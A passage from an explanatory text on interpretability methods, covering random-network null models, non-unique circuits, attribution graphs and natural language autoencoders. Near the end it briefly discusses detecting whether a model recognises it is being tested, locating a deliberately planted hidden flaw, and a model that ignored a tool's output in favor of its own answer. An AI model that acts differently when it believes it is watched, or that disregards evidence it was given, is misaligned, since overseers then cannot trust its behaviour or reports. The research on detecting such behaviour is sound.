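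Unlike the salmon's responses, the probe's success probably isn't pure chance, because a random network still carries information about its input. The network gives the word "awful" the same starting list of numbers, called an embedding, every time it occurs, and the random layers turn this list into others that still depend on it. A probe can learn to predict a bad review from these traces of "awful", even though the network itself has learned nothing about film reviews.

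Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, found a related problem with sparse autoencoders. They trained autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of these models with random weights. For 100 features from each autoencoder, a large language model wrote a description based on texts that activated the feature. The language model then saw texts with some tokens marked and used the description to judge whether the marked tokens activated the feature. The score is the probability of ranking a correctly marked text above an incorrectly marked one, so guessing gives 0.5.

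For the largest Pythia model, the trained network's scores overlapped with those of its random copies. The gap was wider for the smallest model, where the random copies scored lower.

Many of the descriptions of random networks may well be correct. If a feature is active only on the word "the", then "the word 'the'" is a perfect description, and it gets a high score whether or not the network has learned anything. The mistake is to treat the score as evidence of a learned concept. Heap and colleagues therefore also measured how widely each feature's activity is spread over different tokens, using entropy:

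*H* = −Σ *p*(*t*) log₂ *p*(*t*)

Here *p*(*t*) is the share of the feature's activity that falls on token *t*. A feature that responds to a single token has an entropy of 0, and one that responds equally to eight tokens has an entropy of 3. In the trained networks, entropy rose from layer to layer, as expected if later layers represent more abstract things. In the random networks, entropy stayed lower, and most features responded to only one or a few tokens.

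Entropy can't replace the description score, though. Heap and colleagues also ran a control that gave every occurrence of a word a new random embedding. The features in this control had high entropy because they responded to noise, and their descriptions scored close to chance. A feature with both high entropy and a high description score is better evidence of an abstract concept than a feature with only one of these.

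The problem may also be worse for language than for other data. Heap and colleagues cite experiments on chess in which sparse autoencoders extracted considerably more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones. They suggest that language differs because words are already sparse and meaningful before any network processes them. A word like "serendipitous" appears in few texts and has a definite meaning, whereas a useful chess concept such as a fork need not be rare.

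### Testing a result against null models

A null model is a comparison system that lacks the claimed mechanism, such as the same network with random weights. To test a result, the researcher applies the same method to *B* null models and counts how many score at least as high as the target network:

*p* = (1 + number of null models that score at least as high) / (*B* + 1)

Suppose a probe reaches 84% accuracy on the trained network and at least 84% on 3 of 100 random networks. Then *p* = (1 + 3) / (100 + 1) ≈ 0.04. If the trained network were another draw from the random family, it would rank this high about 4% of the time. The formula adds 1 to both numbers because it counts the trained network as one of the networks, so *p* can never be zero. The smallest possible value is 1/101, or about 0.01, with 100 random networks, and 1/21, or just below 0.05, with 20.

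*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* applies the test to three kinds of probe, each time with 100 null models. Probes for sentiment in the trained BERT did much better than guessing in every layer, but they did not do significantly better than probes on the random networks in any layer. Their advantage over those probes grew in later layers, however, so it would be wrong to conclude that BERT learned nothing about sentiment.

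Probes for parts of speech, such as noun or verb, do better on the trained network than on the random ones only in the middle layers. The other layers may still contain this information. The null test measures only what training added, and much of the information is already in the embeddings and survives the random layers, so a probe can find it whether or not the network was trained.

The last probe predicted the latitude and longitude of places from their names, using a Pythia model with 160 million parameters. The null models kept the trained embeddings but had random layers. The embeddings alone accounted for about 45% of the variation in location, and this fell to about 38% after the random layers. The trained layers did slightly better than the random ones, but the random networks' results varied so little that the difference in the last layers was about 25 standard deviations. The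 layers had clearly learned something about geography beyond what was in the embeddings, but a researcher who compared the probe only with guessing would have credited them with much more.

Testing every layer brings back the salmon's problem of false positives from running many tests. The version of BERT used here has 12 layers. If the tests were independent and training had made no difference, the chance of at least one layer passing at the 5% threshold would be 1 − 0.95¹², or about 46%. The layers depend on each other, so the real figure is probably lower, but it is still more than 5%. A strict correction divides 0.05 by 12, which lowers the threshold to about 0.004. No result can reach that threshold with 100 null models, because it requires at least 239.

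### Choosing a null model

Null models differ in what they destroy, and therefore in the question they answer.

| What the researcher changes | Question |
|---|---|
| Randomizes all weights | Did training matter at all? |
| Randomizes the layers but keeps the embeddings | Do the layers add anything to the embeddings? |
| Randomizes one block of layers | Does the result depend on what this block learned? |
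| Rotates the activations at random | Does the result depend on these particular neurons? |
| Shuffles the labels | Could the method fit any labels? |
| Uses a partly trained network | Did the result appear before training was complete? |

A useful null model destroys the claimed mechanism and keeps as much as possible of everything else. Rotating the activations, for instance, makes sense as a test of a claim about single neurons, because it mixes them. It is useless as a test of a linear probe. If *R* is the rotation, *w* the probe's weights and *h* the activations, then

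(*Rw*)·(*Rh*) = *w*·*h*

so a new probe can simply rotate its weights too and make the same predictions. The null model would score as high as the target even if the probe had found something the network really uses.

A null model can also be too easy to beat. If Heap and colleagues had compared their random networks only with the control that gives each word a new embedding every time it appears, even the random networks would have looked full of meaningful features. They also found that random weights with the same average and spread as the trained ones gave results closer to the trained network's than the weights from the start of training did. The scale of the weights therefore accounts for some of the apparent success, and a null model should match it.

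The usual null model for a circuit is a random set of components of the same size, as in Shi and colleagues' tests, but this comparison can't show that the circuit is specific to one task. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), circuits made of whole attention heads and MLPs shared many components across examples of a task, and ablating those components did more damage than ablating a random set of the same size. But the circuits for different tasks also consisted largely of the same MLPs, so the greater damage may only show that these MLPs matter for almost everything the network does. To support the claim that a circuit belongs to one task, a researcher should compare it with the circuit for another task. Circuits made of individual neurons were specific to their tasks but varied too much between examples.

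None of these comparisons can establish that an explanation describes the right mechanism. A trained network that outperforms its random copies has learned something, but several explanations may fit what it learned.

### Counting the explanations that pass

The small network with two hidden units has only one working circuit, because removing any unit or connection makes at least one answer wrong. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained slightly larger networks on the same task. These were still small enough for a computer to list every circuit. Their main example had two hidden layers with three neurons each.

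They searched for explanations in two ways. In the circuit-first search, they ran every possible part of the network on its own and kept the 85 circuits that gave the right answer on all the test inputs. For each circuit, they then looked for ways to interpret every neuron as a logic gate, such as "and" or "or".

A neuron can have more than one such interpretation. If it adds two inputs that are each 0 or 1, its value is 0, 1 or 2. It computes OR if we count it as "on" above 0.5, but AND if we set the threshold at 1.5. Méloux and colleagues accepted an interpretation only if the neurons that followed had consistent interpretations. Even so, they found an average of about 536 interpretations per circuit, and 45,543 across all circuits.

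The algorithm-first search started with an algorithm and used interchange interventions to find groups of neurons that could carry its variables. It tested two of the 56 formulas of limited depth for this task on this network. It found 159 different mappings with an interchange-intervention accuracy of 100%, leaving out any that a broader mapping already covered. Both formulas had perfect mappings, so neither the algorithm nor its location was unique.

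The two searches provide evidence of different strength. The circuits only had to be sufficient, and removing them to see what changed would probably have eliminated some. The interpretations had to be consistent with the neurons' values but did not have to pass any intervention test. The 159 mappings are more troubling because they passed a causal test, although that test compares only outputs and can miss a wrong connection.

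Méloux and colleagues repeated the experiment with other networks. Among networks with at least one valid explanation, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the circuit-first search and from 8 to 3,700 in the algorithm-first search as the hidden layers widened from two neurons to five. The circuit-first figures are too low because the researchers looked only at circuits that omitted more than 30% of the network. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one valid mapping, and none had exactly one interpretation of one circuit.

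Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, up to about four gates. One possible reason is that a network with more tasks to learn has less spare capacity for alternatives. Large language models have many more tasks to learn but also many more components, so it is hard to predict from these results how many explanations they would have.

Nobody can enumerate the circuits of a large network, but it's possible to find more than one. Méloux and colleagues trained a network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, and gave its last layers only three neurons each. They found 3,209 working circuits in those layers. Joining each one to all of the earlier layers gives a different working circuit for the whole network.

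Several later papers look for the same problem in language models. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* reports signs of it in Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) describes circuits in one language model that hardly overlap, although each can perform the same task and intervening on each has an effect. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of small groups of neurons in three families of language models, using ordinary questions. Alternative circuits were common when the model's confidence in its answer was low and less common when it was high.

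Non-uniqueness isn't inevitable, however. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) examined GPT-2 small and five models with the same architecture that differed from one another only in the random numbers used in training. All six were at least 98.9% accurate at identifying indirect objects. To find which sets of attention heads are enough to carry the relevant information, the researchers tested all 16,384 subsets of the 14 most influential heads. GPT-2 small needed three heads, and each of the other models needed two. They also tested all 10,296 pairs of each model's 144 heads. Exactly one pair was enough in each of the five other models, and no pair was enough in GPT-2 small.

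In each of those five models, only one circuit of at most two heads met the fixed criterion. This is compatible with finding circuits that barely overlap elsewhere, since larger circuits leave more room for alternatives. But circuit size also varied with how strict the criterion was. At one threshold, a model's smallest circuit went from two heads to three and back to two during the second half of training.

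### Underspecification and overdetermination

Identifiability is the property that the available evidence singles out one explanation, up to differences that everyone agrees don't matter. Whether an explanation is identifiable depends on the questions, the admissible explanations and the error measure, as well as on the network. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, which Méloux and two of the same colleagues also worked on, treats non-identifiability as one of four ways in which an interpretability result can fail:

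- *Estimation error*: the researcher has too few inputs or interventions to measure the scores accurately.
- *Misspecification*: no admissible explanation answers the questions well. This happens when someone uses rotations to look for a variable that the network stores in some other form.
- *Non-identifiability*: several explanations answer the questions equally well.
- *Mismatched claim*: the researcher measures one thing and claims another.

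More data reduces estimation error but not the other three. The random BERT is an example of a mismatched claim, because a probe's accuracy measures what someone can read from the activations, but it is easily taken as evidence of what the network has learned. Activation patching can lead to a similar mistake. Patching a component has a well-defined effect, but a large effect doesn't prove that the mechanism is located there, because other components may be able to do the same job.

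Non-identifiability has two sources. In *underspecification*, there is not enough evidence to choose between explanations. For example, the truth table of the small network fits both the wiring rule and its rival, and many different probes may fit a large set of activations. In *overdetermination*, the network contains several mechanisms that could each produce the behavior alone, such as the two identical subcircuits in Wang and colleagues' imaginary network.

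*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* illustrates overdetermination with a network that has one input, *X*, which is 0 or 1. Two hidden units, *A* and *B*, both copy *X*, and the output is "*A* or *B*". Three circuits reproduce the network's behavior perfectly: *A* alone, *B* alone, and both together. The table compares them with the network. Components outside a circuit stay at 0, so intervening on them has no effect on that circuit's prediction.

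| Experiment | Network | *A* alone | *B* alone | *A* and *B* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *X* = 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| *X* = 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| *X* = 0, set *A* to 1 | 1 | 1 | **0** | 1 |
| *X* = 0, set *B* to 1 | 1 | **0** | 1 | 1 |
| *X* = 1, set *A* to 0 | 1 | **0** | 1 | 1 |
| *X* = 1, set *B* to 0 | 1 | 1 | **0** | 1 |

Ordinary runs leave all three circuits in contention. Interventions on single units leave only the circuit with both.

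Asking more questions, especially about interventions, is also the general remedy for overdetermination. In a large network, it is hard to know which interventions to try, because a backup pathway may operate only in certain contexts. A high score on one set of swaps doesn't prove that an incompatible explanation would score lower on the same set.

The main remedy for underspecification is to allow fewer explanations, for example by requiring probes to be simple or features to be sparse. But the restriction is an assumption that may exclude the true explanation. Even if the best remaining explanation has a low error, the restriction may have removed a rival that fits just as well, so readers need to know about the restriction.

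More questions can also cure underspecification, as the swap that refuted the rival rule did.

### The argument from uniqueness

These results suggest an argument against treating interpretability explanations as stand-in models at all:

1. A stand-in model describes the network's mechanism, so there can be only one for each behavior.
2. Many explanations of the same behavior pass interpretability's tests.
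3. Therefore these explanations are not stand-in models.

The conclusion doesn't follow. Incompatible explanations can't all be true, but one of them may be, just as one of five suspects without an alibi may have committed the crime. Whether an explanation corresponds to the network's parts doesn't depend on how many others pass a test.

The first premise is also too strong. The two-unit description of the small network's hidden layer and the description of the layer as counting inputs are both correct, at different levels of detail. Multiple explanations are a problem only if they contradict each other. Méloux and colleagues therefore define explanations as incompatible only if they address the same behavior and simplify the network in the same way, but describe different algorithms or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network.

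Someone who claims that an explanation describes the network's mechanism needs evidence against its incompatible rivals, and the tests in Méloux and colleagues' experiments didn't provide it. If all 159 mappings contradicted each other and nothing else favored any of them, a researcher who picked one would have less than a 1% chance of being right. Better evidence can solve this problem.

One response is that explanations don't have to be unique to be useful. The Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics use different quantities but make the same predictions, so physicists don't have to choose between them. Méloux and colleagues give an example from interpretability, in which Makelov and colleagues showed that distributed alignment search can activate dormant pathways, and Wu and colleagues replied that the method's explanations still made it possible to predict and manipulate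 the network.

This defense works well for an explanation used as a predictive model. It works less well for one used as a stand-in model because, unlike the two formulations of mechanics, rival explanations that agree on ordinary inputs may predict different results for interventions. For example, if an engineer believes that *A* alone produces the behavior of the network with two copies, and removes *A* to suppress that behavior, nothing will change.

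Another response is to choose the simplest explanation. Scientists often do this, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi have proposed simplicity criteria for interpretability. But Méloux and colleagues found that neither simplicity nor sparsity could single out one explanation in their networks. They also doubt that we should dismiss a completely different explanation just because it needs one more neuron.

The network with two copies shows that simplicity can fail, even in principle, to settle which explanation is right. The simplest circuits are *A* alone and *B* alone, and swapping *A* and *B* leaves the network unchanged. Any rule that picks one of them must rely on something other than the network's structure, such as the order of the letters. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proves that no preference that treats the two units alike can choose between them, however complicated it is. Simplicity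 also favors the wrong answer here, because the circuit that survives the interventions is the larger one.

Two mirror-image explanations differ in more than their labels when someone needs to know which unit is which. "*A* alone" and "*B* alone" give opposite predictions in four rows of the table, so someone who plans to change *A* can't treat them as the same. Exact symmetry is probably rare in trained networks, but a slight difference in size between two pathways is only a weak reason to believe that the smaller one is the only one operating. Unless further experiments can decide between the explanations, an honest report would include the whole set, since either pathway is sufficient and both fit the evidence.

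A third response is that different circuits may be the same mechanism at a higher level. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* compares this to degeneracy in biology, where structurally different parts perform the same function. Sun and Toneva (2026) make the idea precise in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* by calling two interpretations equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other.

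Under this definition, two descriptions can be compatible without being equivalent. For example, a network that implements the two-unit description of the hidden layer also implements the description that counts inputs, but a network that keeps the count in a single unit implements only the counting description.

No one can check every possible network, so Sun and Toneva propose an approximate test that compares two networks, without requiring anyone to say what algorithm either of them uses. It starts by making variants of each network through changes to components outside its circuit, which should leave the mechanism intact. It then checks whether each network's activations are more similar to those of its own variant than to those of the other network. Similarity here means how well a linear transformation can turn one set of activations into the other. If the mechanisms are the same,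 the network's own variant should be closer only about half the time. With *s* as the number of times it is closer, over *n* rounds of two comparisons each, the score is

congruity = 1 − |*s*/*n* − 1|

If the network's own variant is closer in 100 of 200 comparisons, then *s*/*n* = 1 and the score is 1. If it is closer in 180, the score is 1 − 0.8 = 0.2, which suggests different mechanisms.

Sun and Toneva first tested this method on networks whose mechanisms they knew. The task was to tell whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six programs, four that sort the list and two that count, and made 100 networks from each. All 600 networks were at least 96% accurate. Pairs of networks made from the same program scored high. Pairs from different sorting programs averaged 0.43, and pairs from a sorting program and a counting program averaged 0.01.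 The method can therefore distinguish mechanisms that accuracy can't, and it gives related mechanisms intermediate scores.

On sentences with indirect objects, scores averaged 0.13 between GPT-2 and Pythia models, compared with 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families. Earlier researchers had found that the two families use different circuits and that Pythia models of different sizes use the same one. If such results hold up, a researcher could study a small Pythia model and apply the explanation to a larger one. Some pairs from different families scored higher than expected, and Sun and Toneva can't explain why.

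This partly supports the third response, because it shows that networks with different weights and components can share a mechanism in a testable sense. But researchers still have to choose among rival explanations of one network. They need a circuit before they can make the variants, so a mistake about the circuit can carry over into the comparison. The result also depends on the level of description and on which maps are allowed. If any map is allowed, every circuit counts as an implementation of a sufficiently coarse interpretation, and equivalence becomes trivial.

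Experiments can test whether rival circuits are equivalent, and sometimes they are not. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) compares circuits that result from different but defensible choices in the analysis and finds that they are not functionally interchangeable.

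## Explanations taken from a substitute network

The circuits compared so far, equivalent or not, were all parts of the network they were supposed to explain. Some of the most detailed explanations of large language models have a different source. Researchers train a second, more readable network to imitate the target, work out how the imitation reaches an answer, and offer this as an explanation of how the target reaches it. The argument has two steps:

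1. The substitute network produces the behavior by a certain mechanism.
2. The substitute resembles the target, so the target produces the behavior by the same mechanism.

The substitute's mechanism is comparatively easy to describe, because its designers made it readable. It is harder to show that the target's mechanism resembles it. Matching outputs are weak evidence of this, as the small network with two hidden units shows. Suppose someone trains a substitute for that network, and the substitute ends up with one hidden unit for each half of the rival rule, "*a* and not *b*" and "*b* and not *a*". Its outputs are all correct, but a description of its two units is true only of the substitute and false of the target.

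Matching outputs are even weaker evidence when the substitute was trained to match the target's outputs. Such training tends to produce a match whether or not the two networks have similar mechanisms, so a false explanation would usually pass this test too.

Matching the target's internal activations is a stricter requirement that rules out this substitute. It doesn't rule out the altered network in which *h*1 also feeds into *h*2, because only an intervention reveals the extra connection.

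### Cross-layer transcoders

Anthropic, which develops the Claude language models, has built substitutes for much larger networks. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) replaced a transformer's MLPs with a *cross-layer transcoder*. A transcoder predicts an MLP's output from its input, so it imitates a step of the calculation, whereas a sparse autoencoder reconstructs the activations it receives. Only a few of the transcoder's features are active at a time, and people can often label them.

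"Cross-layer" means that a feature reads the activations at one layer but can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. For the third layer, the equations are

*z*₃ = *f*(*A*₃*x*₃)

*ŷ*₃ = *D*₁₃*z*₁ + *D*₂₃*z*₂ + *D*₃₃*z*₃

Here *x*₃ is the list of numbers that the third layer reads, and *z*₃ lists how active each of that layer's features is. *A*₃ and the three *D*s are tables of learned weights, and *f* sets values below a threshold to zero. The result, *ŷ*₃, is an estimate of the MLP's true output *y*₃. Training reduces the squared difference between the estimated and true outputs, summed over all layers, plus a penalty for active features.

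Ameisen and colleagues trained transcoders with up to 10 million features for an 18-layer research model and up to 30 million for Claude 3.5 Haiku. Replacing a model's MLPs with the transcoder, while keeping its attention heads, produces a substitute that is itself a complete language model. The best substitute for the 18-layer model had the same most likely next token as the original model in about 50% of test cases. The test excluded tokens that the original model predicted wrongly or with more than 80% confidence, so easy words did not inflate the score. In the remaining cases, the substitute can hardly explain the original model's prediction, because it predicts a different token.

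One reason for the gap is that the transcoder learned from the target's own activations. When the whole substitute runs, each layer instead receives inputs that earlier errors have changed, and the errors build up.

### Filling in the errors

To explain a single prediction, Ameisen and colleagues therefore make a corrected substitute for that one prompt. They run the target on the prompt, record the difference between each MLP's true output and the transcoder's estimate, and add the difference back as a constant. They also take fixed values from this run for the attention patterns, which determine where each head copies information from, and for the scaling factors that the transformer applies to its activations. The corrected substitute then matches the target's activations and output exactly.

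The corrections guarantee this exact match, so it isn't evidence that the substitute resembles the target. Suppose a part of the target computes *x*² and the substitute computes 4*x*. At *x* = 3, the target gives 9 and the substitute gives 12, so the correction is −3 and the corrected substitute gives 9. A substitute that always outputs 0 would also match, with a correction of 9. The two corrected substitutes give different outputs only when the input changes. At *x* = 4, keeping the same corrections, the target gives 16, the first substitute gives 16 − 3 = 13, and the second still gives 9.

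The researchers use the corrected substitute to compute an *attribution graph* for the prompt. Its nodes are the active features, the prompt's tokens, the candidate outputs and the errors. The strength of a connection is the activity of the earlier feature times its weight on the later one, so a feature with activity 2 and weight 0.5 contributes 1. Even a short prompt can produce millions of connections, so the researchers prune the graph to about a tenth of its nodes. This reduces the share of the behavior it accounts for by about 20%.

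Error nodes mark the parts of the model's computation that the explanation leaves out. They connect to later nodes but have no connections from earlier ones, so nobody can trace what caused them. The transcoder's average reconstruction error was about 11.5% for the 18-layer model and 21.7% for Claude 3.5 Haiku, but some cases were worse. When the prompt was a scrambled request for malware, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, and the researchers could not trace why the model refused.

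Fixing the attention patterns causes a different kind of gap. In one prompt, the name "Aunt Sally" appears and a later sentence breaks off after "Aunt". The graph connects the earlier "Sally" to the prediction "Sally", but doesn't show why the heads attended to the earlier word. They attended to it because "Aunt" came before it, which the older induction-head explanation covers. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen et al., 2025) later extended the method to attention patterns.

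Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues applied attribution graphs to Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). They estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and describe their published examples as success cases. Such examples can show that a mechanism exists on certain prompts, but not how common it is.

### From Dallas to Sacramento

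In one of these examples, Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku an unfinished sentence about the capital of the state that Dallas is in, and it correctly added "Austin". The model might work out that Dallas is in Texas and then look up the capital, or it might have memorized a link between Dallas and Austin. In the attribution graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, and features for the word "capital" activate features that promote the names of capitals. The Texas features and the features that promote capitals together promote "Austin". The graph also contains a shortcut from Dallas to "Austin".

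The explanation so far describes the substitute network. To test whether it also holds for the original model, Lindsey and colleagues pushed the activity of one group of features at a time below zero. When they did this to the Dallas group, the Texas group became less active, the group that promotes capitals hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the group that promotes capitals, the model gave answers that were not capitals.

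They then used a prompt about Oakland to identify the features for California. When they suppressed the Texas features on the Dallas prompt and activated the California ones, the original model answered "Sacramento".

This shows that on this prompt, the original model's answer depends on something the Texas and California features pick out, and that changing it changes the answer as predicted. The model named California's capital, rather than its largest city or the state itself, which suggests that it combined the new state with the request for a capital. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, add that the test is partly independent of the substitute. The features belong to the transcoder, but the answer comes from the original model, and a substitute that got the computation wrong would tend to predict effects that the original doesn't show.

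The swap doesn't show that the Texas step is the only route to the answer, and Lindsey and colleagues conclude that the shortcut operates alongside it. It also doesn't show that the original model has a separate part for each feature, since the researchers grouped the features by hand and intervened on whole groups. An interchange intervention inserts a value from a real run, but here the researchers chose how strongly to suppress one group and activate another, and some swaps with places that are not US states needed a stronger intervention. The swap may therefore have put the model in a state that no sentence would produce.

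Some of the agreement between such experiments and the graph is automatic. Suppose the graph contains a chain in which feature *A* activates *B*, *B* activates *C*, and *C* promotes a word. The experimenters fix the MLP outputs up to a chosen layer and keep the attention patterns constant, so suppressing *A* is almost bound to reduce *B*, whatever the original model normally does. Ameisen and colleagues say this effect comes "for free", and that the informative question is whether *C* and the word change too. For the same reason, Lindsey and colleagues treat changes in the model's output, such as the change to "Sacramento", as their most important evidence.

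Ameisen and colleagues also chose their labels and groups before measuring any effects, so they could not fit the groups to the results. They were less strict about the choice of layer, typically trying the intervention at several layers and using the one with the largest effect. This is a reasonable way to find out whether an effect exists, but it makes the effect look larger than choosing the layer in advance would.

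### Making the same change in both networks

The Dallas experiments test one proposed mechanism. Ameisen and colleagues also tested more generally how closely the substitute network resembles the original model. They disturbed the 18-layer model and its corrected substitute in the same way and compared the effects in later layers.

One layer after the disturbance, the resulting changes in the two networks had a cosine similarity of about 0.8. Identical directions score 1 and unrelated ones score about 0, so 0.8 is close agreement in a space with so many dimensions. With other kinds of disturbance and other starting layers, the similarity was between about 0.6 and 0.8. Agreement then declined from layer to layer, as the direction of the changes drifted gradually, but their size could become badly wrong. A single arrow in an attribution graph is therefore better supported than a long chain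 of them.

Another test ablated every feature in the graphs for 20 prompts and measured the effect on later features in the original model. The rank correlation between the predicted influence and the measured effect was 0.72, so the graphs are fairly good at ranking how strongly features influence later ones, though they can't predict the exact effects.

Arithmetic shows the same difference. To add 36 and 59, Claude 3.5 Haiku appears to use one pathway for the last digit and others for the approximate size of the sum. When the researchers suppressed the features for "ends in 6", the model answered 98, as if it had added 9 and 9 for the last digit and kept the tens digit. By that logic, suppressing "ends in 9" should have given 92, because 6 + 6 ends in 2, but the model answered 91. The results support the separation into pathways but contradict this account of how the last-digit pathway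 works.

These tests also show that a small reconstruction error doesn't prove that the substitute computes in the same way as the target, although a large error does prove that it is missing something. Ameisen and colleagues say that even a transcoder with no error on its training data could have learned a different function, whose outputs would differ from the target's on unfamiliar inputs. In their experiments, larger transcoders reconstructed the MLP outputs more accurately, but the largest ones matched the target's response to disturbances slightly less well.

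The designers deliberately made the substitute differ from the target in one respect. With a separate transcoder for each layer, the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:" gives a graph with a path of seven Copenhagen features, each activating the next. The cross-layer transcoder merges them into features in the first layer, which makes the graph much easier to read. But the per-layer graph also shows Copenhagen and Denmark features strengthening each other from layer to layer, and the cross-layer graph leaves this out. If this also happens in the target, the cross-layer graph is wrong about the target's organization. It may still be right at a coarser level, about which concepts lead to which.

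### Natural language autoencoders

Attribution graphs take considerable time to interpret, but a newer method produces English text directly. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) uses two modified copies of the target network. The *verbalizer* receives an activation from a single layer at a single token, inserted where a word's embedding would normally go, and generates a few short paragraphs. The *reconstructor*, which has only the layers up to the one under study, predicts the original activation from this text.

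Both copies learn at the same time. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression to bring its output closer to the true activation. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning. It writes several texts and receives a higher reward for those that lead to a smaller reconstruction error. Reducing this error doesn't require readable English, and unmodified copies of the target initially produced nonsense. The researchers therefore first trained both copies on Claude Opus 4.5's summaries of the passage leading up to each activation. During later training, a penalty for drifting from this starting point helps keep the text readable.

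The usual score is the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (average of ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖²) / (average of ‖*h* − *h̄*‖²)

Here *h* is the activation, *ĥ* the reconstruction and *h̄* the average activation. If guessing the average every time gives a squared error of 10 and the reconstruction gives 3, the score is 0.7. The autoencoders typically scored between 0.3 and 0.4 after training on summaries, and between 0.6 and 0.8 at the end.

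Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested the method on a finding from the attribution graphs. When the first line of a couplet is "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Claude 3.5 Haiku has active features for rhymes such as "rabbit" at the line break, before it begins the second line. In Claude Opus 4.6, the verbalizer's text for the line break also mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" in this text. They then passed the original and edited texts through the reconstructor and added the difference between the two resulting activations to the model's own activation at the line break.

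When the edit was strong enough, the model stopped ending the couplet with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The edit worked about half the time, and some resulting lines were odd, such as one about "a mouse in a house of a cat".

The experiment shows that the text is connected to something the model uses when choosing a rhyme. It is weaker evidence that the text describes the plan correctly, because the added vector carries the idea of a mouse, and a model might respond to it much as it would to a prompt that mentioned one. Šekrst and Geld make the same point about another of the paper's experiments, in which editing the text changed which answers the model seemed to expect a reward for. The change shows that the state affects the choice, but not whether the state is a belief, a representation of the instructions or a leaning towards a particular output.

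### Identifying an activation and describing it

Šekrst and Geld's main objection concerns the reconstruction score. Their example is a text which states that an activation responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that it is the model deciding to soften bad news. The words "sorry" and "unfortunately" may be all the reconstructor needs to find the right activation. If so, deleting the claim about softening bad news would leave the score unchanged. Replacing it with the claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class would matter only if the new words happened to move the reconstruction. Spelled out, the argument is:

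1. A text earns a good score by enabling the reconstructor to find the activation.
2. A text can do this while making false claims about what the activation does.
3. Therefore a good score doesn't show that such claims are true.

Witnesses can describe a suspect well enough for the police to find him and still be wrong about what he did.

An experiment on Qwen2.5-7B, a language model with about 7 billion parameters, supports the second premise. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* compares two autoencoders that differ only in their initial training. The researchers trained one on ordinary summaries by Claude and the other on statements that they had told Claude to make related to the passage but false. After this initial training, the autoencoder trained on false statements scored 0.33, against 0.61 for the other. After reinforcement learning, it scored 0.68 against 0.70. Yet when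 Claude Opus 4.8 checked the claims in that autoencoder's texts against the passages, it judged 99.3% of them untrue.

The likely explanation fits the objection well. Even when told to write falsehoods, Claude nearly always quoted the last word of the passage correctly, and the reconstructor may need little else. An autoencoder trained only on the final paragraph of each summary, which describes that last word, reached 0.67.

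Few of the claims from the autoencoder with the ordinary start were true either, and the share fell from 21% to 7.6% during reinforcement learning. Anthropic's announcement of the method, *Natural language autoencoders*, reports that the texts became more informative over training, but a text can carry more information about an activation while containing more false statements. Qwen2.5-7B is a small model, and the researchers used a fifth of the documents in Anthropic's own run on it. Claims from Anthropic's autoencoder for Claude Opus 4.6 were true much more often, at 64% for claims about a passage's theme and 24% for claims about details, but its reconstruction score was lower, at 0.61. Scores from two different networks aren't strictly comparable, but these give no reason to treat reconstruction as a measure of truth.

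The score is somewhat sensitive to truth, however. In a test that Šekrst and Geld discuss, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted single claims from the texts. Deleting a true claim harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, and deleting a false claim related to the passage harmed it more than deleting an unrelated false claim. Both trends were noisy. Šekrst and Geld reply that a measure of truth would not favor one false claim over another, and that this pattern is expected if the reconstructor only needs words from roughly the right topic. They seem to be right. All the deleted claims were also about the passage, so the test provides no evidence about claims that the model is planning, hiding or deciding something, which are the claims people most want to check.

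Fraser-Taliente and colleagues do not treat the score as proof. They warn that the verbalizer invents details, for example by naming a king who is never mentioned in a passage about his dynasty. They look for recurring themes in the texts, give more credence to claims that appear at several neighboring tokens, and check their conclusions by other methods. When an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, the verbalizer's texts suggested that the model had taken the user for a native Russian speaker. This led the researchers to training data in which someone had translated the prompts into English but not the responses. In another case, the texts suggested that the model had ignored a tool's output in favor of an answer it had already worked out. Attribution graphs supported this, which is useful evidence, although the graphs also rely on a substitute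 network.

Šekrst and Geld argue that such checks are missing where they matter most. Researchers use the method to detect whether a model represents that someone is testing it, even when the model doesn't write this. The verbalizer's texts mention testing more often on test transcripts than on real conversations, and less often after the researchers make a test more realistic. But a state that only tracks how artificial a prompt looks would produce the same pattern. The evidence can therefore show that some state distinguishes tests from ordinary use without showing that the model suspects a test.

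Despite this objection, the method is still useful when the text only has to suggest where to look. For example, researchers deliberately gave a model a hidden flaw, and automated investigators with access to a natural language autoencoder found the cause more effectively than the comparison methods did. Šekrst and Geld accept this use. They propose reporting the part of a text that identifies an activation separately from the part that describes its role, and marking the description as a hypothesis until an intervention has tested it.

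### The comparison with model organisms

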